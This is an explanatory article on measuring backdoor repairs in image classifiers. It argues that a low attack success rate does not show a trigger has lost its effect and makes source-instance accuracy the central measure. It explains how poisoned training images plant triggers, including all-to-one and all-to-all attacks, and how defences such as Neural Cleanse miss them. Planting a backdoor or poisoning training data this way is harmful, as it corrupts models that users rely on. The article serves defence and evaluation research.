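# Source-instance accuracy in backdoor mitigation: why a low attack success rate does not show that the trigger has lost its effect

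## Backdoor attacks and what a defence is meant to achieve

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Much of the research deals with image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Some of this research studies how someone who has received a backdoored classifier can remove the backdoor and keep the classifier working. Researchers usually judge such a repair by how rarely the trigger still produces the attacker's label. Source-instance accuracy (SIA), called "source inference accuracy" in the research literature, is a more demanding measure. It is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the repaired model labels correctly.

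### How a few images create a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a recipe that later experiments still use. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, gives the copies a false label and adds them to the training set. This is called poisoning. Training then runs much as usual. Since the stamped copies have little in common except the trigger, the easy way to reduce the network's error on them is to associate the trigger with that label. In a network for reading handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the first layer had specialised in recognising the trigger.

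Their more alarming example is a classifier for American road signs. The backdoored network classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on them. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with few poisoned images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition with about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000, and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Their attacker knew nothing about the model and had not seen the rest of the data.

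In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, including ships, frogs and trucks. One of their triggers was a random patch of 3 by 3 pixels, always in the same spot, which covers less than 1% of the picture. They put it on 100 training images from each of nine classes and labelled all 900 as class 9 (trucks). The poisoned images made up less than 2% of the 50,000 in the training set. After training, the model usually classifies a ship or a frog with the patch as a truck.

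In this example, ship is the source class, the picture's true class, and truck is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to predict. A triggered input is a clean test picture with the patch added, and the experimenter keeps a record of its true label. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of pictures without the patch that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, exclude pictures of the target class from ASR. This is sensible because a patched truck classified as "truck" is not a success for the attacker.

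Li and colleagues repeated the patch attack five times, with the patch in a random place each time, and got an average ACC of 91.2% and an average ASR of 95.7%. Only 4.0% of triggered inputs kept their source label.

The model's high clean accuracy makes the attack hard to notice, because tests on ordinary pictures show nothing unusual. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the single-target attacks raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with a network trained without the backdoor, and in some cases lowered it slightly.

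A patch is the simplest kind of trigger. Other attacks blend a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image, add a wave pattern, or warp the image slightly without adding anything. Some attacks give each source class its own target. A backdoor trigger differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered just enough to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial alteration fits one image and fails on others, while a single backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, but only if someone has already put the backdoor into the model.

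### The defender's position

The usual setting for repair is post-training mitigation, where someone has downloaded a model, or paid another company to train it, and now has to make it safe. In the version that Li and colleagues set out, this defender has the whole model, including its weights, and a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples. The defender doesn't have the training data, so they can't find and delete the poisoned images. They also don't know the trigger, the target class, or whether anyone has attacked the model.

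The defender's clean set is small. For CIFAR-10 it was 1,000 images, for a network with around 11 million trainable parameters. Wu and Wang used 500. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a survey with its own benchmark, used as few as two images per class. These sets are too small to train a good classifier from scratch, so the defender works from the suspect model instead. Some users also cannot reject that model and find another. Wang and colleagues mention users with an uncommon task and users who depend on the owner of one particular model.

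The defender can check clean accuracy, at least roughly, but cannot measure ASR, because that requires the real trigger. The experimenters in these papers can measure ASR because they planted the backdoor themselves and can stamp the true trigger on test images after the repair. Measuring SIA also requires the real trigger. Researchers can use both metrics to compare methods in the laboratory, but a user with a suspect model can at best estimate them.

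### Four families of repair

Pruning assumes that particular neurons carry the backdoor and that removing them removes it. The pruning method that appears most often is adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), from Wu and Wang. They searched for the small proportional changes to each neuron's weights and bias that most harm performance on clean images, and found that these changes tend to make a backdoored network output the target class even without the trigger. ANP uses this sensitivity to identify suspicious neurons, then disables them and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Against a patch attack on CIFAR-10, it cut ASR from 99.97% to 0.45%, while ACC fell from 93.7% to 90.2%.

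Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on the clean set to try to remove the trigger's effect. The results of plain fine-tuning depend heavily on the settings. Wang and colleagues tried it on four networks with *BadNets*-style backdoors, and attack success stayed above 93%. Wu and Wang used a higher learning rate and reduced attack success to about 3% on their patch attack, but clean accuracy fell by more than six points. One explanation for the failures, reported by Dunnett and colleagues, is that ordinary fine-tuning cannot move the backdoored weights out of a local minimum. Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation (FT-SAM) tries to move them out by training the model to keep its error low even under the small change to its weights that would raise the error most.

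Distillation, which is related to fine-tuning, trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposes NAD, in which the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model and the student is the backdoored model itself. The student learns to match the teacher's attention maps, which summarise where in the picture a layer's activity is concentrated. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes ARGD, in which the student also matches the relations among those maps. Dunnett and colleagues question what the student in NAD gains by copying the teacher if fine-tuning did not remove the teacher's backdoor.

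Mode connectivity repair (MCR) also adjusts weights on clean data. It finds a path of well-performing models between two backdoored ones and takes a model from along that path. A defender rarely has two backdoored models, so when Li and colleagues tested MCR, they made the second by fine-tuning the one they had.

To unlearn a backdoor, the defender must first compute an estimate of its trigger. Neural Cleanse (NC), the method of Wang and colleagues, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that would make the model assign all other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target, and its pattern is used as the reverse-engineered trigger. The defender then stamps this pattern on some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them. On the six models that Wang and colleagues tried, one pass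 of this training reduced the attack success rate to 6.7% or less.

A reverse-engineered trigger can be a poor match for the real one. Pruning neurons from one face-recognition network reduced the attack success rate with the reverse-engineered trigger to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who relied on the first figure would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was mostly gone.

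Two later methods, implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), skip the separate reconstruction step. They alternate between finding an alteration that makes the current model misclassify images and training the model to withstand it. I-BAU looks for one alteration that works on every image. SAU looks for alterations that make the original model and the partly repaired one give the same wrong answer, on the theory that these behave more like the real trigger.

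The last family adjusts activations, the numbers that neurons pass forward when the network processes an image, and leaves the trained weights unchanged. Li and colleagues observed that a trigger shifts the distribution of these numbers. Their method, batch normalization alteration (BNA), uses a reverse-engineered trigger to shift and rescale them back. Another method, which Dunnett and colleagues list as MM-BD, clips the activations in each channel at an upper limit, chosen to change the model's outputs on clean images as little as possible.

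### Three goals and two measures

Li and colleagues (2023) set three goals for mitigation. The repaired model should assign fewer triggered inputs to the target class. It should also classify triggered inputs correctly, as though they carried no trigger, and stay reasonably accurate on clean inputs.

ASR measures the first goal and ACC the third, but neither measures the second. If the repaired network labels the patched ship "frog", ASR improves because frog is not the target, and ACC does not change because it is measured only on pictures without the patch. If the nine-pixel patch still made the network misclassify every patched picture, but never as truck, the repair would score 0% ASR with no loss of clean accuracy.

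Several of the papers that introduced these methods judge a defence only by ASR and ACC. Wu and Wang describe an ideal defence as one with an ASR near zero and a high ACC. The NAD paper, by Li and colleagues, ranks defences by how much they lower ASR and how little they lower ACC. NC's unlearning step directly pursues the second goal by training the network to give triggered images their correct labels, but Wang and colleagues measured its success only by classification accuracy and attack success. Dunnett and colleagues criticise the MM-BD paper for assuming that clipping restores the correct label without reporting whether it does.

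If a defence stops triggered images from getting the attacker's target label, such as "truck", the attack can reasonably be said to have failed when the attacker needs that specific label, for instance to pass a face-recognition door as a particular employee. That conclusion is much weaker for road signs, where reading a stop sign as anything else is bad enough. Gu and colleagues' original definition of a backdoor attack includes untargeted attacks, which succeed whenever a triggered input gets a wrong label. They built a sign classifier with such a backdoor, and it was right on only 1.3% of triggered images.

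They also ran an experiment in which ASR could not be measured because the attacker's original labels no longer existed. They took a backdoored network for American signs, which had three classes, and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, which had five. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger, a gap of about 13 points. A network originally trained without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same retraining. The trigger therefore still reduced accuracy when there was no target class, and detecting this required the true labels of the triggered signs.

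## How source-instance accuracy is defined and counted

The Swedish-sign network no longer had the target class, so Gu and colleagues could only measure whether it still labeled triggered signs correctly. When the target class exists, the network can assign a triggered input to the target class, its source class, or another class.

### Three shares that add up to one

Take N triggered inputs, none of which truly belongs to the target class. For each one, let x be the clean image, y its source class and t the target class. T(x) is the image with the trigger added, and f(T(x)) is the label that the repaired model f gives it. Then:

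- ASR = (number of inputs with f(T(x)) = t) ÷ N
- SIA = (number of inputs with f(T(x)) = y) ÷ N
- Other-class rate = (number of inputs with f(T(x)) equal to neither t nor y) ÷ N

The model gives each input exactly one label, so each input falls into exactly one of these groups and the three counts add up to N. Dividing by N gives

ASR + SIA + other-class rate = 1.

Papers that report ASR and SIA rarely print the other-class rate, but readers can get it by subtracting both from 100%. For the patch attack in the 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, the other-class rate was 0.3% before repair. After repair with Neural Cleanse (NC), ASR was 1.3% and SIA was 85.3%. The remaining 13.4% of the patched images got a wrong label other than "truck".

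Attack success rate (ASR) and source-instance accuracy (SIA) are separate shares of the same triggered inputs, so they add up to at most 100%. If ASR is 95%, SIA is at most 5%, and the repair has failed. But if ASR is 1%, SIA could be anything from 0 to 99%. An SIA of 90%, however, means that ASR is at most 10%. A low ASR is therefore necessary for a high SIA but not sufficient.

In *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) state that ASR and SIA add up to at most 1. They treat a smaller gap between the sum and 1, which is the other-class rate, as a sign that a defence is better at recovering the correct labels. This interpretation only works when ASR is low. For one of the invisible triggers that Li and colleagues tried, the undefended network had an ASR of 99.89% and an SIA of 0.10%, so the gap was almost zero even though the network recovered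 almost none of the correct labels.

With only two classes, every label is either the source or the target, so the other-class rate is always zero. SIA then equals 1 − ASR and adds no information. For example, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, tested a training method meant to withstand backdoors on emails labelled spam or not spam. With one of their triggers, the new filter correctly classified 54.6% of the triggered emails that had fooled an ordinary filter. The other 45.4% must still have received the attacker's label.

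Li and colleagues' 2023 theorem about SIA assumes two classes, so it is equally a theorem about ASR. SIA is a separate measure only with three or more classes, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the evidence that the two measures diverge has to come from experiments.

### Two defences with the same attack success rate

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes. Suppose an attacker has made "truck" the target, and an experimenter puts the trigger on the 9,000 test images from the other nine classes. Two defences, X and Y, repair the same backdoored network, with these results:

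| | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as truck (the target) | 90 | 90 |
| Labelled as the source class | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled as some other class | 910 | 7,910 |
| ASR | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| SIA | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Other-class rate | 10.1% | 87.9% |

Both defences have equally low ASRs, and their clean accuracy could be identical too. But after defence X the model usually classifies a triggered ship as a ship again, while after defence Y it still misclassifies nearly every triggered image. ASR misses this difference because it counts only how many triggered images receive the attacker's target label, regardless of which labels the rest receive.

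Y's score is also worse than it may look, because a network that called every triggered image a frog would get the 1,000 frogs right and so reach an SIA of 11.1%. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021) applied NC's fine-tuning at several learning rates. SIA was 80.9% with a rate of 0.01, but 11.1% with a rate of 10, which is extremely high for this kind of training. Most likely, the large steps damaged the network so badly that it gave nearly every image the same label.

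Real pairs like X and Y exist, though they are usually less tidy. Li and colleagues (2023) tested defences against a label-consistent attack, which puts the trigger only on training images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. The distillation method ARGD and the activation-correcting method BNA ended with nearly the same ASR, 5.8% and 5.9%, but SIA was 23.5% for ARGD and 80.6% for BNA. In this case clean accuracy would also have revealed the problem, because ARGD had reduced it from 90.6% to 23.6%, leaving the network bad at recognising images with or without a trigger.

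Clean accuracy gives less warning in an experiment from *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compares defences that leave the network unchanged and try to remove the trigger from each image before the network receives it. For such a defence, f in the formulas stands for the cleaning step and the network together. One of these defences, ZIP, damages the image enough to destroy the trigger, then rebuilds the picture with an image-generating model. The trigger was a faint pattern blended over CIFAR-10 images. ZIP cut ASR by about 70 points, from 99.9% to 29.3%, but SIA rose by only about 31 points, from 0.1% to 30.7%. The network assigned the other 40% of the triggered images to classes that were neither source nor target. After the same treatment, clean accuracy was still 78%, down from 93%.

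Some triggered images will be classified as the target class even if the trigger has no effect. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a 2026 paper on poisoned training labels, measures this baseline by training models on clean labels and counting how many triggered images they still assign to the target. The rate was 0.1% for trucks mistaken for deer and 6.1% for dogs mistaken for cats. An ASR of 6% could therefore mean that mitigation removed the backdoor completely in the dog-and-cat case, but only partly in the truck-and-deer case. SIA is also limited by ordinary errors. A good CIFAR-10 network misclassifies several per cent of clean test images, so many of X's 910 stray images may be ordinary mistakes. SIA is therefore best compared with the accuracy of a never-backdoored model on the same triggered images.

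### Which images belong in the count

The formulas apply when no input's true class is the target class. Some papers include inputs that do belong to the target class, which can change both numbers considerably.

Suppose the experimenter also puts the trigger on the 1,000 real trucks. With the backdoor intact, the model labels all 10,000 images "truck", so ASR is 100%. SIA is now 10%, because "truck" is the correct label for the real trucks. The two add up to 110% because each real truck counts towards both. One label in ten therefore appears to have been restored, even though no one has changed the backdoor.

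With balanced classes, this free score is one divided by the number of classes, so it would be only 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. But *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that also has ten classes.

Including the trucks distorts ASR most after a successful repair. If X and Y each recognise 900 of the 1,000 triggered trucks, those correct predictions count as attack successes. ASR then rises from 1% to 9.9% for both defences, because 990 of the 10,000 images are classified as trucks. Y's SIA rises from 11.1% to 19%, while X's hardly changes.

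Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, include target-class images when they compute ASR, so that the denominator stays the same whichever class is the target. They say the difference is small, especially when ASR is close to 100%. Including these images is reasonable for their purpose of finding triggers that work almost every time in unrepaired models. It is less suitable for judging repairs, where ASR should be close to zero and the difference with ten classes is about nine points.

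Other papers leave these images out. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) excludes them in its formula for ASR. Dunnett and colleagues state the exclusion for ASR but not for their version of SIA. If they kept the target-class images when counting SIA, the two figures have different denominators and the sum need not hold. Li and colleagues don't mention the exclusion in their 2023 definitions, but they must have applied it, because they report an SIA of 0.10% for an undefended all-to-one backdoor on CIFAR-10. If a tenth of the images had been trucks, the target class, and the network had classified them as trucks, SIA would have been at least 10%.

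A similar problem arises when the attacker trains the trigger on only one source class. Li and colleagues (2021) made some attacks of this kind and counted ASR only over images from the source class. If they had counted images from all nine non-target classes, and the trigger had no effect on the other eight, a fully working attack would have shown an ASR of about 11% and an SIA above 80% before any mitigation.

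Source-instance accuracy also depends on whether researchers include triggered images on which the attack never worked. In the *BDFirewall* experiments, the undefended CIFAR-10 network still correctly labelled 9.75% of images triggered by WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, so a defence that did nothing would also score 9.75%. Weber and colleagues avoid this by counting only the triggered inputs that fooled the undefended model, so an undefended model always scores 0%.

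The share of successful attacks that a defence reverses gives the defence credit only for what it changed. However, it omits images that the original model classified correctly despite the trigger, so it misses any that the defence causes the model to misclassify. The set of images also depends on which ones fooled the original model, so results from papers that attacked different models are based on different images. Reporting source-instance accuracy (SIA) over all triggered inputs, for both the defended and undefended models, avoids both problems.

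### When a defence refuses to answer

Some defences reject a suspicious input instead of labelling it. STRIP, for example, blends the incoming image with several clean ones and checks how uncertain the network's predictions become. If they stay confident across the blends, a trigger is probably controlling them, and STRIP flags the image. Wu and colleagues distinguish such detectors from defences that try to recover the correct prediction.

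A rejected image has no label, so the three groups don't cover it. In their 2021 comparison, Li and colleagues entered "not applicable" under SIA for the detectors STRIP and B3D. That entry is accurate, but readers can't use it to compare a detector with a repair. Scores can also differ greatly depending on whether rejected images count in the total. If a detector rejects 8,910 of the 9,000 triggered images and the network labels the other 90 "truck", ASR is 1% over all 9,000 images, the same as for X and Y, but 100% over the 90 that received a label.

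The simplest solution is to add a fourth share for rejected inputs and keep all 9,000 in the denominator. The detector then has an ASR of 1%, an SIA of 0% and a rejection rate of 99%. Whether that is better than Y's result depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. If a person reviews them, rejection is much safer than a wrong label. For a car approaching a stop sign, rejection may be little better than a wrong label. Detectors also reject some clean images, which a fair comparison has to count against them.

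### One measure under several names

The word "inference" in "source inference accuracy" comes from a two-step defence that Li and colleagues proposed in 2021. The defence first detects that an incoming image contains a trigger, then uses the network's activations in a late layer to infer which class the image came from. For each non-target class, the defender adds a reverse-engineered trigger to clean images and fits a statistical model to the resulting activations. The defence assigns a new image to the class whose model fits its activations best.

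"Source class inference accuracy" was the score for the second step, and it could be much lower than the score for the first. For a backdoor trained with a faint chessboard trigger on images from all nine non-target classes, the method detected 99.97% of the triggered images but named the right source class for only 69.5%. In 2023 Li and colleagues shortened the name to "source inference accuracy" and applied the measure to repaired classifiers in general, including ones that don't detect triggers.

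Other researchers use different names for the same idea. Wu and colleagues call it "robust accuracy" and Dunnett and colleagues call it "recovery accuracy", and both also include it in composite scores. Huo and Wolter (2025) call it "poisoned accuracy" in *NT-ML*, and *BDFirewall*, also from 2025, calls it "poisoned sample accuracy". Dunnett and colleagues remark that the measures have different names in different papers but serve the same purposes.

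Different metrics can have similar names. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reports a "poison test accuracy", which sounds like poisoned accuracy but is ASR. A reader who mistook it for SIA would take the best defences for the worst, because a good defence lowers ASR and raises SIA.

Huo and Wolter also dispute how much the measure should count. They think the defender is responsible for stopping triggered inputs from being classified as the target class, but not for restoring their original category. They accept that restoration can serve as an evaluation metric. The disagreement is about goals rather than whether the measure can be calculated. Li and colleagues list correct classification of triggered inputs among the defender's aims. Their position is more sensible for anyone who intends to keep using the classifier, because that person needs it to classify inputs correctly.

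Huo and Wolter's results suggest that it is not unreasonable to expect a repair to restore the correct label. In a network with a patch backdoor, the correct class was among the two highest-ranked labels for more than 80% of triggered images, even though the top label was usually the attacker's. In many cases, then, the correct class ranked second, and a good repair might move it to first. SIA counts only the top label, so a correct class in second place does not raise the score.

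Many papers don't report the measure under any name. Abad and colleagues' review describes attack performance using only ASR and clean accuracy. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, a 2026 study of language models, lists the same two measures in its metrics section.

### Robust accuracy in the study of adversarial examples

"Robust accuracy" is the most confusing of the names, because researchers who study adversarial examples already use it for something else. They usually mean the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters each image separately, looking for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit.

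SIA involves no such search. The attacker chose the trigger, or a rule for generating it, before the model was trained, and the experimenter applies it. The trigger also doesn't have to be small in the sense used for adversarial examples. With a nine-pixel patch, the attacker can change those pixels by any amount.

A model can have high source-instance accuracy (SIA) but low adversarial robustness. A network without a backdoor will usually classify a ship correctly despite a tiny patch in the corner, so its accuracy on triggered images is high. The same network may misclassify the ship after a change too slight for a person to notice, if someone designed the change for that image. High SIA is evidence only about the trigger used in the test, so it doesn't show that the model resists alterations in general.

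Weber and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to backdoors. This technique adds random noise and combines many predictions to prove that a small enough change cannot alter the answer. For backdoors, they also add noise to the training data. For CIFAR-10, they trained 1,000 networks on differently noised copies of the data and let them vote. With a one-pixel trigger, the vote was correct on 42.9% of the triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network. They call this measure "empirical robust accuracy", and it is SIA restricted to successful attacks.

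They also report a "certified accuracy" of 24.5%. An image counts towards this figure only if it gets its correct label and there is a mathematical guarantee that the vote would have been the same if the training data had contained no trigger. Another 18.4% of the images got the correct label without this guarantee.

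## All-to-one and all-to-all attacks

In the patch attack described earlier, the model classified every triggered picture as a truck, whatever it showed. An attacker can instead make the wrong label depend on the picture's true class, so that the model classifies triggered ships as trucks and triggered frogs as horses. This changes what a low attack success rate (ASR) implies, and it defeats several defences that search for a single target class.

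### How the attacker assigns targets

Number the K classes from 0 to K − 1, and let G(c) be the label that the attacker wants for triggered inputs from class c. The two main settings are two choices of G:

- In an all-to-one attack (A2O), G(c) = t for every class c, where t is one fixed target.
- In an all-to-all attack (A2A), G(c) = (c + 1) mod K. Each class goes to the next one, and the last class goes back to class 0.

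Attack success rate (ASR) becomes the share of triggered inputs with f(T(x)) = G(y), while the formula for source-instance accuracy (SIA) stays the same. For all-to-one (A2O) attacks on CIFAR-10, 9,000 test images count, because images already in the target class are excluded. All 10,000 count for all-to-all (A2A) attacks, because no class is its own target.

All-to-all attacks date back to *BadNets*, where Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to add one to any triggered digit, so that a triggered 3 was classified as a 4. In the same experiments, they ran one-to-one attacks, in which the trigger caused one chosen digit to be classified as another. They tested all 90 such pairs of digits.

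*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks between A2O and A2A. In an all-to-X attack (A2X), the attacker sorts the source classes into X groups and gives each group its own target class, using a single trigger for all groups. A2O is the case X = 1, and A2A is the case X = K. One of the paper's two-target mappings for CIFAR-10 assigns triggered cats, dogs and frogs to the truck class and the other seven classes to the dog class.

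An attacker can also reach several targets by using a different trigger for each. Wang, Tian and colleagues treat this as a set of all-to-one attacks, and their results support this. A detection method called IBD, with an unlearning step added, kept ASR below 40% against many-trigger attacks for every number of targets they tried, but left it at 72.5% against an attack with one trigger and ten targets.

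### Why an all-to-all backdoor needs the source class

An A2O network can ignore the rest of the picture once it detects the trigger, because every triggered image gets the label "truck". An A2A network still has to tell a triggered ship from a triggered frog, because it must label the ship a truck and the frog a horse.

Gu and colleagues described an idealised A2A backdoor made of three networks. One classifies normally, the second is a copy with its output labels permuted, and the third detects the trigger and selects which of the two outputs to use. A real attacker has to fit all of this into the one network that the user asked for, but the idealised version shows the limit on ASR. If the second network recognises the source class of a triggered image with probability a, it outputs the attacker's label with probability a, so ASR = a. If it mistakes a ship for a frog, it outputs "horse",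 which is not the label the attacker wanted for a ship. An A2A backdoor should therefore succeed about as often as the network recognises the source class of triggered images, while an A2O backdoor can succeed more often.

Measurements in *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fit this account. The paper tested three attacks in both settings: WaNet, which warps the image; IAD, which generates a separate trigger for each image; and Bpp, which coarsens the image's colours. In the A2O versions, ASR was between 97.9% and 99.9%, about five or six points above the same network's clean accuracy. In the A2A versions, it was 91.9%, 90.6% and 84.7%, between two and ten points below clean accuracy.

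The digit experiments show the same pattern on an easier task. The all-to-all attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images, close to the network's 0.48% error on clean images, and 9 was the hardest digit with or without the trigger. None of the 90 one-to-one attacks failed on more than 0.09% of triggered images.

A2A backdoors are also harder to plant. When Wang, Tian and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set (100 images, or about ten per class if spread evenly), the ASR was 87.8% for the A2O attack, 50.7% with five targets and 43.8% with ten. Early in training at a higher poisoning rate, the network's error on poisoned images fell quickly in the A2O attack. With ten targets it was higher than the error on clean images, as one would expect if the network has to learn to recognise the classes before it can shift them. In five-target attacks, patch triggers reached about 90% ASR,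 while triggers blended over the whole picture stayed below 80%. Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the overlay interfering with the features that the network needs to recognise the class.

All this evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments traced how the network gets from a triggered ship to "truck". Wang, Tian and colleagues explain pruning's failure by saying that a triggered input must first be recognised as its own class, but they don't test this separately.

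If the account is right, it is encouraging for recovery. Suppose an A2A backdoor works on 92% of triggered images. For those images, the source class is the one just before the predicted class. Someone who knew this rule, and knew which inputs carried the trigger, could turn an ASR of 92% into an SIA of 92% without changing any weights. A defender knows neither, so this isn't a usable defence, but it shows that the network's output retains information about the source class.

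In an A2O attack the output is always "truck", so it doesn't identify the source class. The network may still represent that class internally, as Huo and Wolter's finding about second-ranked labels suggests, but the attack works just as well if it doesn't. A2X attacks fall between A2O and all-to-all attacks. The two-target mapping above only requires the network to separate cats, dogs and frogs from everything else, so its success doesn't show that the network can still tell a triggered cat from a triggered frog.

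A repair that removed only the shift should therefore give an A2A network a high SIA, though this is an inference that the ASR figures from these papers can't confirm. But if the backdoor relies on the same neurons as ordinary classification, it may be difficult to remove without damaging classification, especially by pruning.

### What a model scores if it ignores the picture

A repair can also fail by leaving the network unable to recognise anything that carries the trigger. The table compares the expected scores of two such models with those of an intact backdoor and a clean model, for ten equally common classes. The intact A2A backdoor and the clean model are both assumed to recognise 91% of triggered pictures and to spread their errors evenly, 1% to each of the nine wrong classes.

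| Model | A2O: ASR | A2O: SIA | A2A: ASR | A2A: SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact backdoor | 100% | 0% | 91% | 1% |
| Clean model | 1% | 91% | 1% | 91% |
| Same non-target label for every triggered input (any label in A2A) | 0% | 11.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Random guess among the ten labels | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The intact A2A backdoor reverses the clean model's results, giving a high ASR and a low SIA. Its 1% SIA comes from images that the network mistakes for the class just before their own, so the backdoor's shift to the next class happens to produce the correct label.

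The A2O entries in the third row are those of the network that calls every triggered picture a frog, with an SIA of 1/9 and an ASR of zero. In an A2A attack the same network is right about 1,000 frogs out of 10,000. "Frog" is also the attacker's label for the 1,000 dogs, since frog comes after dog in the CIFAR-10 order. Both measures are therefore 1/10. (If the constant label in the A2O case were "truck", the scores would be those of an intact backdoor.)

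The two bottom rows are examples of a general rule. Suppose a model gives a triggered input label j with probability q_j, whatever the source class. With K balanced classes, its expected scores are:

- A2O: ASR = q_t and SIA = (1 − q_t) ÷ (K − 1)
- A2A: ASR = (q_0 + … + q_(K−1)) ÷ K = 1/K, and SIA is the same sum divided by K, so also 1/K

A model whose predictions don't depend on the image can have any ASR under an A2O attack, including zero, but its expected ASR under an A2A attack is always 1/K. So if an A2A attack on CIFAR-10 ends with an ASR well below 10%, the model's predictions must still depend on the source class, though they may be wrong. For example, a model that shifted every class forward by two places instead of one would have zero ASR and zero source-instance accuracy.

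The A2O problem appears in published results. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested its method, SAU, on a CIFAR-10 VGG19 network with a trigger that lays a wave pattern over the picture. ASR fell from 99.8% to 0.11% and clean accuracy rose from 81.7% to 84.9%, but SIA was only 10.8%, slightly less than the 11.1% that a network would get by giving every picture the same non-target label. The wave pattern doesn't make the pictures unrecognisable, because SAU reached an SIA of 58.0% against the same kind of attack on a different network design.

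SAU's training objective allows this outcome. When the original model and the partly repaired one give an altered image the same wrong label, SAU penalises the repaired model for that label. It doesn't reward the correct label on that image, so any other label avoids the penalty.

The table also helps interpret the small ASRs that remain after mitigation. A clean model's ASR can't exceed its error rate, so at 91% accuracy it lies between 0% and 9%, depending on how many of the model's errors match the attacker's rule. The plus-one rule on CIFAR-10 doesn't match the common confusion of cats and dogs, because deer comes between them in the class order. Even a pair that the model confuses 6% of the time would add only 0.6 points to the ASR, because it is one of ten pairs.

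An A2A ASR of a few per cent can therefore come from ordinary error or from substantial damage. Suppose that after a repair, the network recognises 70% of triggered images as well as clean ones, but its prediction for the other 30% does not depend on the image. ASR is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%, and SIA is 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 10% = 66.7%. An undamaged model whose usual confusions partly match the attacker's rule could have the same ASR with an SIA of 91%. In an A2O attack, the same damage would lower ASR to 0.7% if the network never predicted "truck" for the damaged images, so ASR would rank the worse repair as better.

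An ASR of about 10% in an A2A attack on ten classes deserves particular suspicion because ASR alone can't distinguish between two outcomes. The network's predictions on triggered images may no longer depend on the image at all, in which case SIA is also about 10%. Or the repair may have worked on nine images in ten and left the backdoor active on the rest, in which case SIA is about 82%.

### Defences that look for a single target

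Neural Cleanse (NC) relies on the target class having an unusually small reverse-engineered trigger, but in an all-to-all attack every class is a target. When Wang, Tian and colleagues ran NC on attacks with several targets, the reverse-engineered triggers were similar in size for all classes, so NC found no outlier and classified the model as clean.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, acknowledge the same problem with their detector. For each class, it computes how far the network's score for that class can be pushed above its scores for all the others, and it flags a class whose value is abnormally large. If all ten classes are targets, there are no normal classes to compare with. Wang, Xiang and colleagues could still separate these attacked networks from clean ones almost perfectly by comparing their values, but a defender who has only the suspect model can't make that comparison.

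Xu and colleagues tested repairs on their three A2A attacks. Their own method, BAN, searches for small changes to the neurons' weights and biases that most increase the network's errors on clean images. It then fine-tunes the network to classify those images correctly both with and without the changes. BTI-DBF(U) trains a generator of possible triggers without first choosing a target. FeatureRE reconstructs the trigger as a pattern in the network's internal features, for one target class at a time. ASR after each repair was as follows:

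| A2A attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF(U) | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 91.86% | 18.03% | 91.96% | 1.72% | 1.11% |
| IAD | 90.62% | 3.72% | 91.20% | 3.72% | 1.13% |
| Bpp | 84.68% | 1.58% | 83.87% | 2.05% | 1.38% |

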